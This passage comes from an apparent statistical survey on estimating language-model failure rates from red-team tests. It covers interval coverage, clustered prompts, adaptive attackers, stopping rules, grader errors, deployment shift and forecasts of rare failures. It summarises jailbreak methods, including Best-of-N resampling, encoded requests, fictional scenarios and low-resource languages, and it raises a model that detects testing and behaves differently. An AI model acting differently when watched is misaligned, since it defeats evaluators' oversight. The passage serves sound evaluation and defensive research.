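| 10 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97.1% |

The uniform-prior bound has 100% coverage for λ below 3 because even a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 3. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with 500 attempts requires an upper bound of at least about 0.6% on the failure rate, however safe the model is.

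Two-sided coverage is a poor guide to how an upper bound performs. At λ = 10, the normal interval misses the true rate in 7.4% of tests, and in 6.7% it makes the dangerous error of lying wholly below it. The uniform-prior interval misses in 3.7% of tests and lies wholly below the true rate in only 1.0%. Tony Cai studied one-sided intervals in 2005. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) summarizes his point that some methods do badly as one-sided intervals but well as two-sided ones, because the errors in the two tails cancel. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) adds that skewness makes good one-sided intervals harder to construct. The skewness is greatest when failures are rare, which is also when the evaluator most needs the bound.

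Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, reports that Cai found the one-sided normal and Wilson intervals very poor, while the Jeffreys bound performed well. This fits work going back to Welch and Peers, recounted by Cousins and colleagues, which shows that the Jeffreys prior makes credible and frequentist bounds agree to the lowest order in large samples, though Cousins and colleagues warn that the result needs care for discrete data. The 85% coverage just above λ = 1.92 is consistent with these findings, because in the Poisson limit the expected number of failures stays small however large n is. An evaluator should therefore not rely on the Jeffreys bound's good general record when a test finds no failures.

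### What an average over rates can hide

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage averaged over many true rates, and found that the normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. They tested nominal levels from 80% to 99.5% and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. The standard errors were about a tenth of a percentage point, so the normal interval's shortfall is not noise. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, also fell short, while the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals did well.

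The uniform-prior interval was bound to do well on average, because the true rates were drawn from the same prior used for inference. Average coverage can be good even if the interval always misses very low rates. With 500 attempts, the equal-tailed interval never contains a true rate below 0.005%, but a uniform distribution puts only 0.005% of its probability there, so these misses lower average coverage by about 0.005 percentage points.

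Bowyer and colleagues recognised that drawing the true rates from the same prior used for inference might favour the Bayesian method, so they also tested mismatched priors. They kept the uniform prior for inference but drew the true rates from three narrower distributions: Beta(10,10), centred on 50%; Beta(100,20), centred on about 83%; and Beta(20,100), centred on about 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then wider than necessary, but the excess width shrank quickly as the data grew. They also simulated 3,000 data sets at each of three fixed true success rates, 50%, 80% and 95%, with similar results.

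The 95% success rate is the closest the experiment comes to a rare failure, since it means a failure rate of 5%. At that rate, the binomial formula gives the uniform-prior interval an exact coverage of 86% with 3 questions, 91% with 10, 94% with 30 and 97% with 100. Those tests have 0.15, 0.5, 1.5 and 5 expected failures. So the experiment includes small values of λ, but only because the samples are tiny. It does not include a failure rate of 0.1% or budgets of several hundred attempts.

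Average coverage changes under a distribution that better resembles well-trained models. Suppose their failure rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1%, and each model gets 500 attempts. The equal-tailed uniform-prior interval then has an average Poisson coverage of about 53%. Most of the misses occur for models whose failure rate is below 0.005%. Setting the lower end to zero after a test with no failures raises the average to about 96%, and the Jeffreys interval reaches about 97% without that adjustment. An evaluator who quotes an average coverage therefore has to say which distribution of failure rates it averages over, and why real models should follow that distribution.

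### The dispute over average and worst-case coverage

Statisticians disagree about which of these numbers a 95% label should describe. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) restates the traditional definition, which requires a confidence interval to have at least its nominal coverage at every value of the parameter. Cousins and colleagues defend that view for particle physics, arguing that averaging over the unknown parameter makes little sense for a frequentist because the parameter has one fixed value rather than a distribution. They cite Casella, and Corcoran and Mehta, as statisticians who also prefer too much coverage to too little.

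Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend intervals whose coverage oscillates around 95%. They suggest the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer and, for larger samples, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures to the data and then uses the normal formula. Thulin gives three arguments for accepting such intervals. The lowest coverage may occur at parameter values nobody cares about, typically near 0 or 1. Many standard methods, such as the bootstrap, also reach their stated level only on average. And even a worst-case guarantee is approximate when the model is itself an approximation.

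Average coverage is useful when someone reads many intervals together. Dembinski and Schmelling (2021), in *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments*, describe a physicist who estimates a detector's efficiency in many bins and draws a curve through the results. If the curve is right and the intervals have 68% coverage, it should pass through about two-thirds of them. It passes through Clopper–Pearson intervals more often, so the physicist may accept a curve that does not fit. An evaluator who compares failure rates across dozens of attack types with a fitted trend has the same reason to prefer intervals whose average coverage matches the stated level.

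The argument about parameter values near 0 fails for red-team tests, because evaluators want to measure rates near 0. Thulin calculated the lowest coverage of three nominal 95% intervals over true rates from 1% to 99%. With 250 trials, the lowest coverage was about 88% for the Jeffreys interval, 93% for the Wilson interval and 94% for the Agresti–Coull interval. Even with 2,000 trials, neither the Jeffreys nor the Wilson interval had a minimum above 94%.

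The 88% coverage occurs when the true rate is 1%, at the edge of that range. If a test of 250 attempts finds no failures, the Jeffreys interval ends at 0.999%, just below the true rate. This happens in 8% of tests. The interval also misses the true rate in the 4% of tests that find six or more failures. At true rates under 1%, the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 93%. Brown and colleagues found that in large samples it drops to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.18/n. For 250 attempts, that is a failure rate of 0.07%, which is outside the range Thulin examined but ordinary for a well-trained model.

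The guarantee also requires only a slightly longer interval. Thulin shows that in large samples the Clopper–Pearson interval is longer than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, whatever the true rate and the confidence level. The one-sided bound is higher by about half of that. In a test of 500 attempts, these differences are 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, equivalent to one extra failure and half of one. The difference is larger when there are few failures. After a test with no failures, the Clopper–Pearson 95% upper bound is higher than the Jeffreys bound by the equivalent of about 1.1 failures. But the Jeffreys bound's coverage also falls to 85% when failures are few, so the higher bound gives the evaluator protection that the Jeffreys bound lacks.

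One could instead widen an approximate interval until its worst-case coverage reaches 95%. Thulin found that, for samples of 1,000 to 1,500, the Jeffreys interval needs a nominal level of about 96% to do this. In one example with a true rate of one half, the adjusted interval needed 186 more observations than Clopper–Pearson to reach the same expected length. Some exact intervals are shorter than Clopper–Pearson, but several of them can fail to shrink when the confidence level is lowered. In *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests*, Thulin and Zwanzig prove that among intervals without this defect, Clopper–Pearson is optimal for a proportion and its counterpart, the Garwood interval, is optimal for a Poisson mean.

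Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, keeps the Clopper–Pearson formula but lowers its nominal level until the average coverage, over a distribution of true rates the analyst chooses, is 95%. In a study where 4 of 96 vaccinated children caught influenza, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.2% to 10.3%, and averaging over a uniform distribution narrows it to 1.3% to 9.8%. For proportions near 0, Thulin recommends a distribution with more weight there, such as Beta(1/2,1/2). The method gives shorter intervals, but the evaluator still has to defend a prior, and a reader who rejects that prior can rely only on the lower nominal level.

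Worst-case coverage is the better standard for a claim that one model's failure rate is below a threshold, because good coverage for other models does not make up for a bound that is too low for this one. The uniform-prior upper bound meets that standard almost exactly, so a Bayesian can meet the standard and still use the posterior. Average coverage is a reasonable aim for a table of many failure rates that nobody will use as limits, provided the average gives realistic weight to rates near zero.

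Thulin also argues for exact intervals on the grounds that in many applications one can be fairly certain the count is binomial. Red-team evaluators can seldom be that certain. Every coverage figure here assumes independent attempts with a common failure rate, and repeated or related prompts can violate that assumption.

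## Dependent prompts, adaptive attackers, mistaken graders and untested uses

A larger test does not fix a wrong model. The model assumes independence, a common failure rate, correct grading and relevance. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) derives how the posterior behaves when the data come from a distribution outside the model.

### What more data does to a wrong model

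Under their conditions, the posterior still approaches a normal curve, and its width still shrinks like 1/√n. It concentrates around θ*, the value whose predicted distribution is closest to the real one. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's real probability and its probability under the model.

The posterior may also have the wrong width. Its variance approaches 1/(nV), where V is the second derivative of the divergence at θ*, while the variance of the estimate across repeated tests is S/(nV²), where S is the average squared score. These variances agree when the model is correct, because S and V both equal the Fisher information. If the model is wrong, S and V can differ, and the estimate's variance is then S/V times the posterior variance, however much data is collected.

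Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which a statistician assumes that observations are normal with variance 1, but the real variance is σ². The 95% credible interval for the mean would have to be σ times as wide to have 95% coverage. If σ is 3, its coverage is 49%, and if σ is one half, its coverage is above 99.9%. Coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, depending on σ.

These figures are for coverage of θ*. If the true failure rate differs from θ*, the probability that the interval contains the true rate tends to zero as the test grows, because the interval closes in on θ*. In red-team tests, dependence between attempts mostly affects the interval's width, while grading errors and unrepresentative prompts shift its centre.

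### Related prompts

Kaur points out that benchmark authors generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. A model that resists one member of a family will probably resist the others, so the later members add less information than the first.

Suppose that n attempts fall into independent clusters of m, that each attempt fails with probability θ, and that any two attempts in a cluster have correlation ρ. Each attempt has variance θ(1−θ), and each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρθ(1−θ). The number of failures in a cluster therefore has variance

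mθ(1−θ) + m(m−1)ρθ(1−θ) = mθ(1−θ)[1 + (m−1)ρ].

Adding up the n/m clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed rate:

θ(1−θ)/n × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. It is also the ratio S/V in Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem if each cluster counts as one observation.

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the example Kaur uses, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A test of 500 such prompts is about as precise as one of 147 independent prompts. The ordinary 95% interval should be 1.84 times as wide. Without that widening, its coverage in large samples is only 71%.

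Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss of precision on a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which is probably higher than in most red-team tests. On a software benchmark, where the clusters were code repositories, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.03.

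Results were strongly clustered by scenario in Anthropic's prompt-injection test of Fable 5.1, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and had an overall success rate of 9.26%. If the attempts had been independent with that success rate, the chance of no success in a given scenario would have been 0.9074²⁰⁰, or about four in a billion, but nine scenarios had none. If the rates vary between scenarios according to a Beta distribution, a correlation of about 0.2 between attempts in the same scenario reproduces both figures. The design effect is then about 41, so the 8,000 attempts give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The 95% interval for the success rate per attempt widens from 8.6–9.9% to roughly 5–13%.

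Clustering matters less when the evaluator cares only about the listed prompts. Suppose each prompt has its own fixed failure rate and the model answers it m times, with fresh randomness each time. The answers are then independent, and the variance of the observed rate is θ(1−θ)(1−ρ)/n. This is slightly below the binomial value, so the ordinary interval is a little too wide. But most safety claims treat the listed prompts as a sample from a larger population, and then the design effect applies.

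Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) calculate Wilson intervals for jailbreak success from 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each, treating the 5,000 prompt–seed pairs as the sample size. This is defensible if the intervals describe only those 1,000 prompts. For jailbreak prompts in general, the design effect could be as high as 5, which would make the intervals too narrow by a factor of 2.2.

The unit of a published count can also be unclear. Kaur examined the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. The card reported that, for four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that graders judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the testers had sampled five for each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was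 enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20, so the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were bad, which suggests strong correlation within that prompt.

### Putting the clusters into the model

Bowyer and colleagues describe a Bayesian remedy that gives each cluster its own failure rate. The rates follow a Beta(dθ, d(1−θ)) distribution with mean θ. A larger d makes the rates vary less, and the correlation within a cluster is 1/(1+d). Averaging over a cluster's unknown rate gives a beta-binomial distribution for its number of failures. The evaluator puts priors on θ and d and updates them on the cluster counts. To compute the posterior, Bowyer and colleagues draw many pairs of θ and d from the priors, weight each pair by the probability it gives the data, and resample according to the weights.

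They simulated clustered data and compared several intervals, including a CLT interval with a standard correction for clusters. Only the Bayesian interval from the clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. They again drew the simulated rates from the priors used for inference. Those priors made the clustering severe, with a median correlation of about 0.6, and spread the average rates evenly from 0 to 1. The experiment is good evidence that ignoring clusters is harmful, but it does not test the clustered Bayesian model on rare failures.

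The Bernstein–von Mises theorem can apply to this larger model, but it requires the number of clusters to grow, so for this purpose the prompt-injection test has a sample size of 40. If a test has no failures, its results also provide almost no information about ρ, because every cluster has the same count. The table gives the 95% upper credible bound after 500 attempts with no failures, in 20 clusters of 25, with a uniform prior on θ and ρ assumed known.

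| Correlation within a cluster | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 13.3% |

With a correlation of 0.1, dividing 500 by the design effect and applying the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.0% instead of 1.2%, because the design effect corrects a variance, while a bound after no failures depends on the probability of a zero count. Kaur therefore advises evaluators to report the Clopper–Pearson bound for the actual counts and a bound from a beta-binomial or similar model, and warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula. Clustering also makes a test with no failures more likely. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in this test is 0.7% if the attempts are independent and 8.4% if the correlation is 0.1.

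An evaluator could take ρ from an earlier test that found more failures, but would have to assume that failures cluster in the new model as they did in the old one. Qiu estimated ρ from 15 pilot questions and widened the intervals for other questions by the square root of the design effect. Coverage for clustered samples rose to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated data did worse, with 85% coverage when there were only ten templates. But Qiu's correction was not enough for the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, the kind of quantity many jailbreak benchmarks report, where coverage was as low as 76%.

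A simpler solution is to count clusters instead of attempts. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) does this for repeated attacks on the same text sequence, because their outcomes are correlated. It gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.30% after no successes on 998 independent trials. If each sequence is a trial, that limit applies to the share of sequences an attacker can break within the stated budget, however many attempts the budget allows. Evaluators who cannot model the dependence can at least disclose it. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports an exact interval for the difference between two versions of a model on 542 items, then lists the sources of uncertainty the interval omits, including clusters of tasks, the choice of benchmark and repeated runs.

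### Attackers who learn from each response

Many human red-teamers read each response before writing the next prompt. Their chance of success changes from probe to probe as they learn, so the probes have no single failure rate. Kaur concludes that the whole campaign is the trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a new operator or random seed and no information from the first.

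Counting each probe, rather than each campaign, as a trial can make a test look far more conclusive than it is. With a uniform prior, 100 independent attempts without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 2.9% on the failure rate per attempt. One unsuccessful campaign gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the probability that a campaign succeeds. Ten unsuccessful campaigns lower this bound to 24%, and 58 lower it to just under 5%. A single campaign can still be strong evidence for one specific hypothesis over another if it would nearly always break an unsafe model and rarely break a safe one, but evaluators seldom know those two probabilities.

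Automated attacks also tend to stop after their first success. The Best-of-N attack that Monteuuis and colleagues studied tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and stops when the grader accepts one. This complicates any rate calculated from the combined attempts, because hard requests contribute more attempts than easy ones. Suppose one request succeeds in 50% of attempts and another in 1%, and the attacker tries each until it succeeds. The first takes 2 attempts on average and the second takes 100. Over many repetitions, the pooled success rate is about 2%, although the average of the two rates is 25.5%.

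### When to stop testing

Even if every attempt is independent and has the same failure rate, coverage depends on the evaluator's stopping rule. For a model that fails in 0.6% of attempts, an evaluator might run exactly 2,000 attempts, stop at the first failure, or stop as soon as the 95% upper credible bound falls below 0.6%, with a limit of 2,000 attempts. The table gives the approximate coverage of one-sided 95% credible bounds under each rule, using a uniform prior.

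| Stopping rule | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 attempts | 95% | 94% |
| First failure | 99% | 70% |
| Upper bound below 0.6%, or 2,000 attempts | 86% | 94% |

Stopping at the first failure makes the estimated failure rate too high on average. If that failure comes on attempt N, the observed rate is 1/N, and early failures pull the average up. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average observed rate is about 0.7%. The upper bound is therefore conservative, but the two-sided 95% interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time, and when it misses, it nearly always lies above the true rate.

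Testing until the bound looks good is more dangerous. The model can first pass after about 500 attempts if it has had no failures, which happens 5% of the time. If it has had exactly one failure, the evaluator can continue to about 790 attempts, and the model passes if no more occur. This adds 2.6 percentage points to the probability of a false claim. The model has further chances to pass at about 1,050 attempts with two failures, 1,290 with three, and so on, and by 2,000 attempts the total probability of a false claim is about 14%. With no limit on attempts, a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.6% would be certain to pass eventually.

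For a given record of attempts, the posterior is the same under all three stopping rules. The probability of a particular sequence of x failures and n−x passes is θˣ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ. A rule that uses only past results to decide when to stop multiplies this by a factor that does not contain θ, and the factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

A Bayesian can reply that this is correct, because attempts that an evaluator might have run but didn't are not evidence about the model. Suppose two laboratories each observe 499 passes and then a failure, but one had planned 500 attempts and the other had planned to stop at the first failure. Their exact frequentist upper bounds are 0.94% and 0.60%, although their records are identical. The Bayesian bound is 0.94% for both. Also, if the true rates of many models follow the evaluator's prior, 95% credible bounds contain 95% of those rates under any of these stopping rules.

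The reply is convincing about what one record shows, but less reassuring to a regulator, who cannot assume that the prior is right and deals with developers who can choose when to stop testing. A regulator who wants to limit false approvals should fix the testing budget in advance or calculate the error rate of the planned stopping rule. The Bayesian argument also requires counting every attempt on the model. A developer who restarts the count after each failure, without changing the model, discards data and gets a wrong posterior.

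### Graders and rare failures

When failures are rare, almost all the outputs that a grader sees are harmless, so a small rate of false alarms can produce most of the apparent failures. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. An appendix to Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gives the apparent failure rate:

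q = sθ + f(1−θ).

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless outputs. The share of outputs it flags is then q = 0.1% + 0.5% × 0.999, or about 0.6%. In 5,000 attempts, that is about 5 real failures and 25 harmless outputs. The best-fitting value θ* in Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem is therefore about 0.6%. A larger test narrows the interval around that value, which makes it less likely to contain the true rate. The table uses the equal-tailed 95% interval with a uniform prior.

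| Attempts | Expected real failures | Expected false alarms | Coverage of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25 | Below 0.01% |

If s and f are known, the evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (q−f)/(s−f).

In the example, this gives (0.6% − 0.5%)/0.995, or about 0.1%. The uncertainty is still large. After 3 flags in 500 attempts, the credible interval for q runs from 0.22% to 1.74%, which the formula converts to −0.28% to 1.25% for θ. A Bayesian can avoid negative rates by using the equation for q in the likelihood and keeping the prior on θ.

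The correction also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, f. If f is 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the same apparent rate implies a true rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. To measure a false-alarm rate near 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 19,000 harmless outputs. The red-team counts cannot be used to estimate f, because they depend only on q.

Missed failures distort the estimate less than false alarms do, but they are more dangerous because they make the system look safer than it is. If a grader catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms, a true failure rate of 0.1% appears as 0.08%. After a test with no flags, the evaluator should divide the rule-of-three bound by 0.8, which raises it by a quarter.

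Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 100 times without any jailbreak. They counted an attack as successful if the grader accepted at least one of the 100 answers. The simplest grader, which accepts any answer that contains no refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 100%. A language model that scored answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness gave 50%, and a classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%. With a uniform prior, the 95% intervals from the first two graders are 93% to nearly 100% and 37% to 63%. These do not overlap, although both come from the same experiment.

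Some of the accepted answers were incoherent text that merely lacked a refusal. In another part of the study, the attacker translated requests into languages with little training data. The phrase matcher counted 144 of 150 cases as successes and the language model counted 4. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No grader was consistently the strictest. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and the language model found 56.

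The graders may define success differently, so their disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the language model against independent labels. One of the researchers informally reviewed the repeated answers and estimated a success rate of about 42%. That estimate supports the language model over the phrase matcher, but it was subjective.

When one successful attempt is enough to count a request as a success, each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. If errors are independent, a grader with false-alarm rate f will wrongly flag a request at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1−f)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a 1% rate and 50 attempts, 39.5% of requests would look like successes even if no answer was harmful. A grader that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be too inaccurate for deciding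 whether an attacker ever succeeds.

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same jailbreak. Monteuuis and colleagues asked language-model graders for up to ten verdicts on each jailbreak. When they required all ten to be harmful instead of just one, the measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the graders' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero, though a grader can still repeat the same wrong verdict at that setting.

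Reviewing the flagged outputs often takes less work than estimating f, because there are few of them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of three Anthropic models in which a panel of five language models reviewed every apparent success and at least four had to agree. If each reviewer wrongly accepted 10% of harmless outputs independently of the others, the panel would accept only 0.05% of them. If all five made the same mistakes, the panel would accept 10%, the same as a single reviewer. Reviewing only apparent successes also cannot find failures that the first grader missed.

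### From tested prompts to real use

Even if the attempts are independent and the grades are perfect, the interval describes the failure rate on the test's distribution of prompts, which may differ greatly from the rate in deployment. Kaur shows that, without a further assumption, a bound on the test rate implies nothing about the deployment rate. For example, suppose a model always fails on one type of prompt and never on any other. If this type makes up one in a million test prompts but 99% of prompts in deployment, the model will almost certainly pass a test of 500 prompts with no failures. The resulting upper bound of about 0.6% is correct for the test distribution, but the model's failure rate in deployment is 99%.

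A linking assumption connects the two distributions. For example, suppose no prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. Let Q(z) and P(z) be the probabilities of prompt z in the test and in deployment, and let h(z) be the model's failure rate on it. Then

Σ P(z)h(z) ≤ c Σ Q(z)h(z),

so the deployment rate is at most c times the test rate. With c = 10, a bound of 0.6% becomes 6%. If some deployment prompts can never appear in the test, no finite c works. An evaluator who knows only that such prompts make up at most 1% of traffic, and that the rest resemble the test, has to add a full percentage point to the bound in case the model fails on all of them.

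Evaluators sometimes argue that red-team tests overstate the deployment rate because their prompts are harder than ordinary ones. That may well be true on average, but it is also a linking assumption that needs evidence. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 when compared with user queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary traffic. Kaur notes that they could still resemble real attackers' requests, but nobody has published a large enough collection of those to check.

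Similarity of wording is only indirect evidence of how the failure rate changes between prompts, and that rate can change abruptly when an attacker alters one setting. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested an attack that teaches a model a secret code from examples and then sends a harmful request in that code. They varied the code and the number of examples, which gave 36 configurations, and ran each on the same 100 requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of requests, the average was 16%, and several never succeeded. An evaluator who happened to choose one that never succeeded would have reported no failures in 100 attempts and, with a uniform prior, an upper bound of 2.9%, even though every one of those requests succeeded under at least one other configuration.

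An evaluator can state which conversations a bound covers. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a method that generates multi-turn conversations from a graph of prompts, uses a language model to label the responses, and calculates Clopper–Pearson bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response. Each bound applies to a stated distribution of conversations, so a reader can ask how closely that distribution matches the intended use.

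Even if the test uses the same prompts as deployment, their failure rates may differ. Kaur raises the possibility that a model infers that it is being tested and deliberately behaves differently. Every attempt in the test would then depend on that one inference, so adding more attempts would mostly measure the model's test behaviour more precisely.

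## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

Few red-team budgets are large enough to produce dozens of failures when the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Several recent methods are designed to get more information from each attempt. Some estimate a failure probability for each prompt instead of recording a single pass or failure. Others sample from an altered model that fails often and then work back to the original model's rate. A hundred failures are enough to make a posterior nearly normal, so these methods restore the sample-size premise of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, but only for the quantity the evaluator measured, such as the altered model's failure rate. Inferring the original model's rate from that quantity requires a further assumption that is not part of the theorem.

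### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The failure rate θ is each prompt's probability of producing a failure, averaged over all prompts, and a few prompts can account for most of it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to forecast the highest of these probabilities among the much larger set of prompts a model receives after release.

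They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share S of prompts that score above ψ satisfies, at high scores,

log S(ψ) = cψ + d,

with c negative. The top score among n prompts lies roughly where S = 1/n, so the forecast is

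ψ(n) = −(log n + d)/c.

They fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 fails with a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 fails with a probability above 10⁻⁴. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces −log p by a third. If the line continues, each further tenfold step reduces it by another third, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should fail about 0.2% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

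Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The Gumbel forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The Gumbel forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts.

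Most of these experiments used the probability of one specified harmful answer, which evaluators can calculate exactly from the model's token probabilities. This takes little compute but leaves out harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

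Although the test may include 1,000 prompts, the fitted line depends on only ten of them. Even if the tail has exactly the assumed shape, a slope estimated from ten values has a standard error of about a third. In the example above, an error of that size would change the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to either 0.5% or 4.4%. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work. An interval for the slope would still not account for the possibility that the line bends beyond the last test prompt.

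### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

An attacker can also repeat one request many times. The evaluator then wants to know what share of harmful requests would succeed at least once in N attempts, having made only m attempts at each. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. The share of requests that survive N attempts is then the average of (1−θ)ᴺ over that distribution:

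Γ(a+b) Γ(b+N) / (Γ(b) Γ(a+b+N)) ≈ [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] N⁻ᵃ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The parameter a describes how the distribution behaves near zero, and it controls how fast the survivors disappear. With a = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the previous survivors.

The method estimates a and b from the success counts of all the requests together, then multiplies the observed share of survivors after m attempts by (m/N)ᵃ. The paper tested this on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two target models and two graders, using 10,000 attempts per request as ground truth. Predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

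The simpler method fails because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000. The beta model allows for such requests by using information from the others. When it errs, it tends to underestimate the risk.

As with clustered prompts, the sample size for the Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the number of requests. The paper shows that the variance of the estimated a and b is inversely proportional to that number. With 159 requests and the values a = 0.4 and b = 4, which the paper uses in its simulations, the standard error of a is about 0.036 even if the evaluator knows every request's rate exactly, so more attempts per request cannot reduce it below that. Testing 636 requests would halve it.

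Suppose 42 of the 159 requests survive 100 attempts. The model predicts that 10.5% will survive 1,000, so attacks will succeed on 89.5%. Uncertainty about the parameter *a* alone gives a 95% range of about 88% to 91% for that success rate. The range is narrow because the calculation assumes the beta distribution is correct.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows exactly how much of the forecast comes from the data and how much from the assumed distribution. For a request with failure rate θ, the chance of no failures in N attempts is (1−θ)ᴺ, a polynomial of degree N. Counts from m attempts per request determine the averages of θ, θ², …, θᵐ, and therefore the average of any polynomial up to degree m. They generally do not determine the averages of higher-degree polynomials, even with infinitely many requests.

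The simplest case is a test that makes one attempt at each request and succeeds on 1% of them. If every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, attackers would succeed on 63% of requests within 100 attempts. If instead 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, that figure would stay at 1%. Testing more requests once each would never distinguish between these two explanations, but a second attempt at each request would.

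Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity on public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They calculated the lowest and highest shares of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts that would fit the results of 16 attempts per problem. The highest share was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the problem set. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for the two models tested on one mathematics set shrank to about 3%. Extra attempts per prompt therefore make the forecast depend less on the beta assumption, while extra prompts reduce the sampling error.

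These two aims can conflict. In simulations with a total of 10,000 attempts, the Best-of-N paper found that estimates of a were most stable with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. That allocation is best if the distribution is a beta, but it gives the forecast little protection if the distribution is not.

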